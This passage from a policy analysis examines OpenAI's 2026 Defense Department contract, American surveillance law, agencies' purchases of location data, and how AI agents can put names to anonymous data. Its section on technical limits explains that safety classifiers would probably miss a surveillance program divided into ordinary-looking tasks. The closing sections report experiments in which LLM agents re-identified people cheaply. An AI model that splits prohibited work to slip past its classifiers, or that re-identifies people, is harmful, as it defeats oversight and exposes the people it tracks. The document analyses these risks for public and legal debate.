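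The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, in which an agency collecting data for another purpose also gets Americans' data, often knowing beforehand that it will. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one percent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. Tillipman argues more generally that compliance then depends on how officials describe a task rather than what it does. A definition of surveillance that included foreseeable by-products would have closed most of this gap.

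FISA's definition of "U.S. persons" covers citizens and lawful permanent residents but not people in the country on temporary visas, such as foreign students or engineers on work visas.

OpenAI also said the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This could matter more than the wording on surveillance, because it would keep the models away from the agencies that hold the most data. However, the two sentences that OpenAI published don't mention it. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Carson said he didn't believe the provision was in the contract, since it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, said such an exclusion should be written into a contract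 rather than announced in a tweet.

Even a written exclusion would leave some cases unclear. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff in a joint task force could use the system, and whether the NSA could ask another part of the Department to run a task for it. The NSA is also close to US Cyber Command. Paul Nakasone led both at the same time, and Poulson reports that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command after recruiting him when he was no longer its chief. The exclusion also may not last. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security work, wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place".

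### Later changes in the law

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that a later change to them would not loosen the limits on its models. Mulligan said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing.

If the contract freezes today's rules, it can only add protection. If a future secretary removed the testing requirement from Directive 3000.09, the contract would still require tests. If the secretary made the requirement stricter instead, the Department would have to follow the new policy anyway. However, the contract would also preserve the gaps in today's rules.

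The published wording supports a freeze for the directive but hardly anywhere else. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for "all lawful purposes", "applicable law" or "Department policy". The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and nobody thinks the parties meant FISA as it stood in 1978. When a drafter dates only one source, the natural inference is that the others can change. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted considered OpenAI's reading highly unusual, and thezvi reaches a similar view, allowing that the directive might be an exception. A sentence elsewhere in the contract could settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

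The contract can also change. The Department and OpenAI added the surveillance language within three days, without a vote or public procedure, and they could remove it just as quickly. A contract would therefore come below a directive in the table above. A contract needs two signatures instead of one, but the public learns only what the parties choose to publish.

### Disputed readings

If OpenAI and the Department disagree about whether a use is lawful, the Department acts on its own reading first. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Under ordinary federal contracts, a company must usually keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. Under an "other transaction" agreement like Anthropic's, a company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI didn't identify the type of contract when it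 announced the deal.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Department broke it. But the company would first have to learn of the breach, which might occur in classified work, and by then the Department would have done what the company objected to. A company that terminated over an ambiguous word and then lost in court might owe heavy damages. The government might also stop a company from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

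Secrecy makes disagreement less likely to surface. Laperruque writes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasons for thinking that its purchases of commercial data comply with the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI can hardly contest an interpretation it hasn't seen. According to thezvi, Altman has said both that interpreting the law is not up to OpenAI and that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Department considered them legal. To refuse such orders, the company would have to interpret the Constitution for itself.

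### Contractual and technical limits

A technical limit could avoid these problems, because it can stop a use before anyone argues about it. OpenAI relies on three:

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The models run on servers and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone.
- **A safety stack.** OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the models, including classifiers, which are programs that screen use of the system for prohibited purposes.
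- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers stay involved.

OpenAI contrasts this with rivals that relied mainly on usage policies. Writing in March, thezvi called the contrast unfair, because Anthropic's Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers and on-site engineers who could monitor queries. The District Court later found that Anthropic could neither monitor nor alter Claude Gov once the Department had installed it, which supports OpenAI's contrast. The model may still have carried refusals from its training, but Anthropic had no way to enforce its two restrictions. If OpenAI runs its own classifiers and can update them, it has a power that Anthropic lacked.

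It is less certain how much that power protects anyone. Astral Codex Ten observes that cloud-only deployment does not rule out autonomous weapons, since a model on a distant server can steer a drone over a data link as a human pilot does. It does rule out weapons that must work when the enemy jams the link.

Classifiers can have trouble detecting domestic surveillance because a request to find patterns in a table of coordinates looks much the same whether the coordinates come from enemy trucks or from people in Ohio. The model may also have no way to determine how the Department obtained them. A classifier could catch a crude request for a list of dissidents, but it would probably miss a large surveillance program that analysts had divided into ordinary-looking tasks.

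The Intercept notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how its cleared staff could oversee an organisation of over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

It is also legally unclear whether the safety stack or the promise of "all lawful purposes" prevails when the stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the stack but has published no clause that grants it. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo shows the Department's answer, because its demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" can cover refusals and filters as well as written terms. On that view, a technical limit is secure only if the contract permits it. The March additions give OpenAI a written basis for blocking at least deliberate surveillance.

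Documents from a lawsuit by The Intercept support Tillipman's suspicion about what the Department wants. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that that version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. It remains unclear what OpenAI signed, but nobody denies that the Department asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

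### Trusting the law and trusting a contract

Mulligan's best defence of the deal was her argument that anyone who doesn't trust the government to obey the law has no reason to trust it to obey a contract.

Her argument holds against critics who expect officials to break the law. An official who is willing to run an illegal program in secret will not stop because a supplier's terms also forbid it, and the Department has far more to fear from a criminal statute than from a contract claim. These critics should ask for better inspectors and technical controls rather than stronger contract language. OpenAI's emphasis on its safety stack fits this reasoning.

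Anthropic's worry about surveillance applied even to officials who obey the law. For example, the law allows an official to buy the location records of a million Americans and have a model search them. A contract that permits all lawful uses would allow this too, but one that forbids analysing purchased data on Americans would stop an official who honours her contracts. Contracts can therefore add limits where the law has none, and those limits are most effective when the customer is honest.

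Mulligan may have missed this because she thought existing law covered the issue. When someone asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept calls that false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on such purchases and a Pentagon letter confirming that Defense Intelligence Agency lawyers had approved the agency's purchases of Americans' location data. The contract language her company added on purchased data makes more sense if she was wrong, because a contractual ban would have been redundant if the law already barred the practice.

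In an intermediate case, which is probably the most common, officials sincerely obey the law as their own lawyers read it, but those lawyers read it generously. A contract helps in this case only if the meaning of its terms doesn't depend on that reading. If a clause forbids surveillance "consistent with applicable laws", the same lawyers can give the same answer. They have less room to do so if the clause names the forbidden activity in plain words.

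### The later deals and the civilian clause

On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The Department added Oracle within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

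DW quotes the Department as describing the purpose as "lawful operational use", while eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* gives the terms as "any lawful use". The word "operational" might narrow the permission or might add nothing. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The contracts that The Intercept obtained in September include one for OpenAI's classified deployment, but none yet for the other companies' classified work.

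Some of the new suppliers may be unable to impose technical limits even if they want to. Reflection builds open models, so a customer can hold the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model itself. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights controls a model "on its own terms", whatever the vendor's policy. The vendor would have no equivalent of OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement.

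Anthropic has lost its place with the Defense Department because it refused the clause. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and were already deploying frontier models tuned for military use.

In March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause for civilian procurement, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it would have overridden their written policies but perhaps left in place the refusals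 trained into the models.

After heavy criticism from industry, GSA removed both provisions in June. The new licence covered only the purposes set out in each contract or order, and only the features that the vendor sells commercially (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version took effect on 19 October, and neither Will nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists a return of the lawful-purpose licence among the changes.

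The final clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it, but a vendor's ban on surveillance need not conflict with a licence limited to the work an agency ordered. A civilian agency can therefore probably buy a model with such a ban intact, whereas Hegseth's memo directs military buyers to refuse such a model. The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time and requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, interviewed in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), thinks the clause's demand for "objectivity" leaves officials a little room to put political pressure on vendors. Until GSA completes a formal rulemaking, it can rescind the clause as easily as it issued it.

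## What American law forbids and permits in surveillance

Sean Parnell wrote that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal", but he did not say which law prohibits it. OpenAI's contract lists the likely candidates: the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and the Department's directives.

None of these contains a general ban on mass surveillance. They mostly regulate how officials obtain information, such as by tapping a line or ordering a company to hand over its records. Parnell was right about those methods. No agency may lawfully wiretap a whole American city or, without a warrant, order a phone company to reveal where its customers have been. But an agency that can buy similar records doesn't ask a court first, even if the records cover millions of people.

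### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". Early courts defined a search as a physical intrusion on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about recorded telephone calls, the Supreme Court ruled that officials also conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officials generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must describe the search's scope. If what officials do doesn't count as a search, the Amendment doesn't limit it, however many people it affects.

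Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s put much information outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the government got a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) police learned from a telephone company which numbers a man had dialled. The Court found no search in either case because each customer had voluntarily given the information to a company and so had taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. It is tolerable for deposit slips, but most people now give companies their messages, photographs and whereabouts by using a phone.

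*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for the records that wireless carriers keep of which cell towers a phone connects to. Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because such records show almost everywhere a person goes, exist for everybody and include past movements, and because nobody really chooses to share them. It did not decide whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

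In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location data from Google. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find every phone within 150 metres at around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police looked more closely at nine, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had volunteered the data by switching on Google's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments and said that a person doesn't share private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Six justices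 agreed that there had been a search, although Justice Neil Gorsuch did so for different reasons. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The decision considerably strengthens Parnell's case. An agency now conducts a search when it orders a company to reveal who attended a political rally, even if the rally lasted only an hour.

The ruling's reach beyond location data is less clear. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court has thrown out the third-party doctrine for digital services where the data is sensitive and the user did not hand it over for the company's own sake. Kagan's comparison of Location History with emails, photos and calendars gives them some support, but she distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* rather than overruling them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that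 Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall squarely within the old doctrine, and noted that bank records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist just as well as a phone can. He was criticizing the majority's reasoning, but his examples also suggest how much data the Fourth Amendment may still leave unprotected.

The history of geofence warrants also bears on whether companies should add limits of their own. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) explains that the police in Virginia had a warrant because Google insisted on one, though no court had yet required it. Google also objected that 3,000 geofence warrants already signed by judges were too broad, and police did not pursue 2,500 of them. So for several years a company gave people more protection than the courts did. Google could have dropped its policy at any time, but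 the policy was useful while the law was unsettled.

### FISA and Section 702

Title III of a 1968 crime act governs wiretaps in criminal investigations, and FISA governs surveillance for intelligence. Under FISA's original procedure, officials who want to wiretap someone in the United States must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or works for one. The typical target is an American suspected of spying for Russia. Because officials must show probable cause about a particular target, they could not obtain an order to wiretap a whole city.

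Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The FISA court approves a certification each year that sets the scope of the collection, but it doesn't review individual targets. Senator Ron Wyden explained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (2026) that the government can target such a person if it believes they have foreign intelligence information, even if it doesn't suspect them of terrorism or spying. The government had more than 291,000 targets in 2024, over three times as many as a decade earlier.

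The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans. But when a target in Jordan emails a cousin in Michigan, the agency gets the cousin's messages too. This is incidental collection, and the government has refused to say how many Americans it affects. Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, is sure the number is large. That is very likely, since many of the 291,000 targets must have relatives, customers or editors in the United States.

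Officials can then search the stored messages for a particular American. For years the FBI did so without a warrant, and reformers want Congress to require one. In 2024 Congress required only that the FBI's deputy director approve searches for politicians, journalists and certain other sensitive subjects. Wyden finds no comfort in this because the deputy director is a political ally of the president. According to the account Astral Codex Ten published, officials may query incidentally obtained data in a targeted way but not en masse. If officials follow that rule, it prevents the worst kind of mass surveillance, in which a program searches everyone's messages for disloyalty, but it doesn't prevent a great many separate searches.

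Congress has set firmer limits on data the government already holds when it wanted to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 2002 statute that forbids agencies to disclose information they collected for statistics in a form that identifies someone, unless that person consents. The law therefore gives a person who answers a government survey much more protection than the cousin in Michigan has.

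The 2024 act also expanded who the government can order to help with surveillance. The new wording refers to anyone with "access" to communications, which Wyden reads as including a technician who repairs cable boxes. The Biden Justice Department promised to use the power only in narrow circumstances, but it kept those circumstances secret, and its promise does not bind the present administration.

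Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection has continued, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), because the court approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets collection run until a certification expires. Providers must still hand over data while Congress debates renewal.

Anyone who relies on an official denial about surveillance should also check how the official defines the words in it. Astral Codex Ten's contributors say that the government has used "gathering" to mean building a database and "collecting" to mean searching it. This allowed a director of national intelligence to answer "no" under oath when a senator asked whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, even though it did so in the ordinary sense of the word.

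### The 1947 act, the executive order and the manual

The National Security Act of 1947 limits surveillance the least of the laws on OpenAI's list. It created the Central Intelligence Agency and denied it police powers, and later amendments require the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. The Act sets up institutions and has very little to do with what data an agency may hold on an American.

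Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, matters more because it governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover. Under the order, agencies may collect information about Americans only according to procedures that the attorney general has approved. Intelligence agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The Defense Department's procedures, set out in Manual 5240.01, require an authorised intelligence purpose and forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as worship and protest.

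These rules prohibit some abuses. An NSA analyst who looked up her ex-husband would break them, and so would a unit that compiled a list of people solely because they had criticised the president.

The rules are much looser for "publicly available" information, which the agencies define broadly. A report by a panel of outside advisers, released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022), quotes the definition and cites the Department's manual among its sources. The definition covers what someone has published or broadcast, what anyone can find online, what a casual observer could see or hear, and what is "available to the public by subscription or purchase". That last category includes magazines, but also a file of several million phones' locations if the seller will sell it to anybody.

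Public posts on social media come under the same definition. An agency with an authorised purpose can read and keep them without asking a court. If it wants a large collection, under its procedures it must weigh how much information about Americans the collection contains, how sensitive that information is, and what share of the collection it makes up. The agency does this weighing itself, and the panel doubted that it adequately protects data that people now widely regard as sensitive.

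### One month of one person's movements

Suppose an agency wants to know where a nurse in Denver goes over a month. It could try to find out in three ways.

The law is strictest about wiretaps, though they are the clumsiest way to track the nurse. A wiretap records what she says, so agents must work out her movements from her conversations, and it cannot recover conversations from a month that has already passed. In a criminal case, Title III requires a judge to find probable cause that someone is committing one of a list of crimes and that the wiretap will pick up communications about it. The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail, or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days. In an intelligence case, the agency needs a FISA court order based on probable cause that the nurse is working for a foreign power.

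The agency could instead go to her phone company, which has records of where her phone has been. Before 2018 investigators could get these records with a court order under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, as the police did in *Carpenter*. They had to show only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant to a criminal investigation. Investigators now generally need a warrant based on probable cause for a month of records and, since *Chatrie*, even for an hour of them. The Supreme Court kept an exception for emergencies.

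Finally, the agency could buy the records from a data broker that gets them from apps on her phone. It needs a budget and a contract, but no judge reviews the request and nobody has to suspect the nurse of anything. As Wyden described the government's position, it doesn't need "anything but a credit card". An intelligence agency must follow its own procedures, which may include a lawyer's approval, but no statute requires it to get permission from outside the agency.

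The purchased file may have gaps, since it depends on which apps she uses. It may also identify her phone by an advertising number instead of her name, but that gives her little protection. The ODNI panel wrote that buyers can often identify people in "anonymized" data by using other data that is for sale, and a phone that spends its nights at one house and its working days at one hospital already suggests whose it is. The bigger difference is that a broker has no particular reason to sell the nurse's records alone, so the agency buys a file on a whole area and gets her neighbours' movements as well.

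The law therefore applies its strictest procedure to monitoring one person's conversations and its loosest to a method that can cover the population of Denver. This came about because Congress wrote the rules in 1968 and 1986 for companies that carried communications, before there was much of a market in phone locations. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a phone or internet company may voluntarily give the government about its customers. It generally doesn't restrict a broker that bought the data from an app developer or an advertising firm. So the FBI cannot simply pay the nurse's phone company for her location records, but it can buy similar data from a broker.

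### Whether a purchase is a search

No court has settled whether the Fourth Amendment applies to such a purchase. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government compelled companies to produce records, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes. Astral Codex Ten's contributors thought that *Carpenter* had already put some purchased location data off limits, but the ODNI panel found otherwise. It wrote that a court would call it a search if police took one person's location records from a phone company, but that agencies can buy "the same type of information on millions of Americans" because it is openly for sale.

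There is a respectable argument for letting agencies buy phone data. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government's power to take things, and buying from a willing seller is not taking. If a private detective or a hedge fund can buy the data, it is hard to say that society expects it to stay private. Agencies have also argued that the phone's owner consented. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has added that data linked to an advertising number raises no Fourth Amendment problem because it is not linked to a phone number.

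*Chatrie* weakens the argument from consent. Google had asked Chatrie to switch on Location History, yet the Court did not think he had really shared his movements. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that people who install a flashlight or prayer app have even less idea where their data will end up. They see little sense in a rule that depends on whether the government paid for the data. ICE's argument is even weaker, because a buyer can easily work out whose phone the data came from.

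The argument that companies sell the data willingly is harder to answer, and the wording of *Chatrie* helps both sides. Near the beginning, Kagan writes that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which suggests compulsion. At the end she writes of officials who "access" location records, which a buyer also does. Gorsuch would ask whether the data is the user's own property. He relied on Google's terms, which called it "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. If a company sells a person's property to the police without permission, that person has an obvious complaint. But many apps' terms allow them to sell data, and on Gorsuch's approach those terms might defeat the claim.

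On balance, the Court's reasoning favours the critics. The danger it described comes from the government's ability to look up anyone's past movements, and that danger is the same whether or not the government pays for the data. But this is a prediction about how a court would rule. Until one does, agency lawyers can keep advising that purchases are lawful, and under an "any lawful use" clause the Department can act on that advice.

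### What agencies have bought

At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel would not commit, and answered that the bureau "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in ways consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 law that includes the Stored Communications Act, according to FedScoop (2026). He also said that the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence". His quoted answer does not mention location, but the question was only about location data. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Patel's answer reversed what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023, and that Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases.

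James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said at the same hearing that his agency also buys such information, according to CyberInsider's *FBI confirmed it's buying data that can be used to track people*. The agency is part of the Defense Department, as is US Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data.

In a speech eight days earlier, Wyden said that the Pentagon, the Internal Revenue Service, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the FBI and the Secret Service had bought Americans' location or web-browsing records, and that ICE and CBP had bought records of millions of people's movements. ICE ended one such programme in 2023 after its inspector general and Congress looked into it. According to public reports in 2025, it had started buying again.

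The NSA had a policy of not buying Americans' location data. Joshua Rudd, the president's nominee to lead the agency, would not commit to keeping it when senators asked. Wyden opposed the nomination partly for this reason. The NSA deserves credit for its restraint, but the policy was voluntary, and a new director could end it without breaking any statute that officials have cited.

Nobody has published a government-wide total for data purchases, and for some time the agencies could not have supplied one. The ODNI panel recommended that the 18 parts of the intelligence community start by cataloguing what they buy, because earlier attempts to reconstruct this from procurement records had failed. The privacy group EPIC got the panel's report released through a records request. Its *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) adds that, nearly four years after *Carpenter*,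 the agencies had no common position on what the decision meant for them. An agency cannot be very sure that its purchases are lawful if it has neither a list of them nor an agreed view of the leading case.

The panel also raised privacy concerns, writing that the data for sale includes "information on nearly everyone", of a kind that the government could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all. It warned that misuse could harm people's reputations, emotional well-being and physical safety. The panel's members are hard to dismiss as campaigners because they were advising the director of national intelligence in a classified report.

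The intelligence agencies accepted the panel's recommendations. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) acknowledges that data which seems harmless by itself can "in the aggregate raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns" when analysts have advanced tools, including AI. The framework the agencies adopted in May 2024 creates a category of sensitive purchased data with extra requirements. Under it, agencies are to catalogue the data they hold and periodically reconsider their purchases. The framework improves on the earlier rules, but it is only policy, and the agencies describe it as a baseline that leaves each of them flexibility.

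The Intelligence Community's current definition of purchased information covers more than the panel studied. Its *Commercially Available Information* page includes data that a company voluntarily supplies for the government's exclusive use. Nobody else can buy that data, so the argument that anyone could have bought it does not apply.

### The Department's answer

Emil Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance is not the Department's job. "We're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security," he said, and he called it "crazy" to portray the Department as wanting to do it. He added that the Department doesn't want to intrude on people's privacy or raid their homes with invented warrants.

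The law supports him fairly well, since the Posse Comitatus Act and Executive Order 12333 limit what the Department may do at home. Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI at the Pentagon and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, also thinks the Department has enough policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum. He says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the quarrel with Anthropic was much more about personalities and politics than about policy. But he was talking about policy on AI and autonomous weapons, which the Department can rewrite itself, and he did not say that any statute limits what it can do with purchased data.

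The Department includes the NSA and eight other intelligence agencies, and at least one of them buys Americans' data, so it is too simple to say that the Department has no business with that data. A rule about why an analyst may open a file doesn't limit whose records are in it. A unit that buys phone location data to find militants overseas has a valid foreign-intelligence purpose, even if the same file includes a million Americans.

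Michael also answered Amodei's warning about purchased data with a charge of hypocrisy. "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale," he said, and he called it "sort of nuts" that the Department could not do the same. Many readers will sympathise, because AI companies trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, usually without asking, and are poorly placed to lecture others about consent. Foreign intelligence services can also buy from the same brokers, so a ban on American purchases would not make the data private.

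Michael also had good reason to worry about losing purchased data altogether, and a ban on buying any commercial data would be foolish. Pirate Wires reports that the Department uses purchased data to adapt its AI systems and to understand how people generally behave, which need not involve looking up specific people. The intelligence agencies' 2024 statement cites commercial satellite images as an example of valuable purchased information, because they helped the United States warn its allies that Russia planned to invade Ukraine.

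Anthropic had not asked for such a rule. Its restriction concerned what the Department did with Claude, and it would not have affected an analyst studying satellite images of Russian tanks. The comparison with AI companies also leaves out what each side can do to people. A company that holds the nurse's records can annoy her with advertisements or lose the records to a thief, but a government that holds them can investigate her, put her on a watch list or arrest her. The Fourth Amendment has always bound the government and not private firms for roughly this reason. The fact that companies also collect personal data is therefore a better argument for a privacy law that covers them than for leaving the government free to do the same.

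## How AI changes what lawful data can reveal

When an agency buys location data on everyone in Denver, it gets coordinates, times and device numbers. Someone still has to work out which phone belongs to a particular nurse, where she goes on Sundays and whom she meets there. Until recently that took a trained analyst, so an agency with a few hundred analysts had to choose whom to study, and it had no reason to choose an ordinary nurse.

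The main objection to Parnell's claim about surveillance is that the law relied on analysis being expensive. Lawmakers did not need to write many rules for analysing data an agency already holds, because the expense protected most people about as well as a rule would have. If a model does the analyst's work for a dollar or two, the same rules permit much more surveillance than before.

Dario Amodei made this argument in an email to the Department. He wrote that AI changes surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a passage the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. Anthropic also had the more technical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

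Amodei overstated his case when he said that data bought in bulk was never useful before AI. Agencies had paid for it for years, and *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) recounts that journalists had already identified the owners of phones in broker data. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that studying a whole population this way used to cost too much.

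### Aggregation and the mosaic theory

Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something private when combined, a problem privacy lawyers call aggregation. One location record of a phone at a church hall on a Tuesday evening reveals almost nothing, but records placing it there every Tuesday at the hour when Alcoholics Anonymous meets suggest that its owner attends the meetings.

The mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment holds that a series of observations can add up to a search even if no single observation is one. The government has long relied on similar reasoning to keep its own documents secret. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold details that looked innocuous because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together.

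In the leading surveillance case, police attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, and followed it for 28 days. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington found that this was a search because a month of movements reveals habits that no single trip does. The Supreme Court reached the same result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached a device to private property. But five justices also wrote or joined opinions saying that long-term tracking itself intrudes on privacy. Justice Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for four weeks took a large team of agents. Amodei made essentially the same argument fourteen years later. Alito added that the best remedy might come from legislatures.

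Since then, courts have used the reasoning behind the mosaic theory more often than they have adopted the theory itself. *Carpenter* rested partly on how cheap and easy phone tracking is. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft that photographed most of the city by day, because police could follow the dots that represented people and deduce who they were. That year the Seventh Circuit upheld police filming of a man's house from utility poles for about eighteen months, and declined to apply the mosaic theory unless the Supreme Court required it.

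Those cases are about how police gathered or looked up people's movements. The closest case on analyzing data the government already holds is *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019). The Second Circuit said there that searching emails already collected under Section 702 could be a separate Fourth Amendment event, which must itself be reasonable. No court seems to have applied that idea to data an agency bought.

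Orin Kerr, a law professor and the mosaic theory's best-known critic, has asked how many observations make a mosaic and how an officer can know when she has reached the limit. AI makes these questions harder because what a file reveals depends on who or what analyzes it. In 2026, a model may be able to infer a person's name and illness from a month of coordinates that would have revealed little to an analyst in 2015. It would be odd if lawful files came to count as searches whenever a company released a better model. A statute could avoid this by setting a limit in days or forbidding a type of query.

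### Putting names to anonymous data

Thees and colleagues ran the experiment whose data most closely resembles a broker's. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each one's real home and work addresses, imitating the gaps and errors in a real broker's file. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked out each volunteer's likely home and workplace and searched public registers, company pages and social media for a name. The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, or 42 percent of the volunteers. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. In 2007 a researcher tried something similar on 172 drivers, using a telephone directory, and named about 5 percent.

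The sample was small, and the agents learned from a Swiss building register how many households shared an address. About half the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where a name is much easier to find than in an apartment block. On the other hand, the simulated leisure stops were random, while a real trace would include the person's actual gym and church.

The same rates may well not hold for a million phones, but if they did, the work would cost $2.24 million and a thousand agents working in parallel would finish it in under twelve days. They would name about 420,000 people correctly and 23,000 wrongly. The estimate of wrong names is extrapolated from a single mistake in the experiment, but such errors matter a great deal if the list goes to people who make arrests.

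Models can also identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, removed the names and links and asked an agent with web search to recover the identities. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and mostly declined to guess at the rest, for $1 to $4 a person. People who link to LinkedIn aren't hiding, and the team warns that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The team also doesn't think its agents notice anything a skilled investigator would miss, though they are far cheaper.

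People who have written more are also easier to match. In another test, the team split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them, accepting a few wrong matches. It linked 3 percent of users who mentioned one film in both sets, and 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

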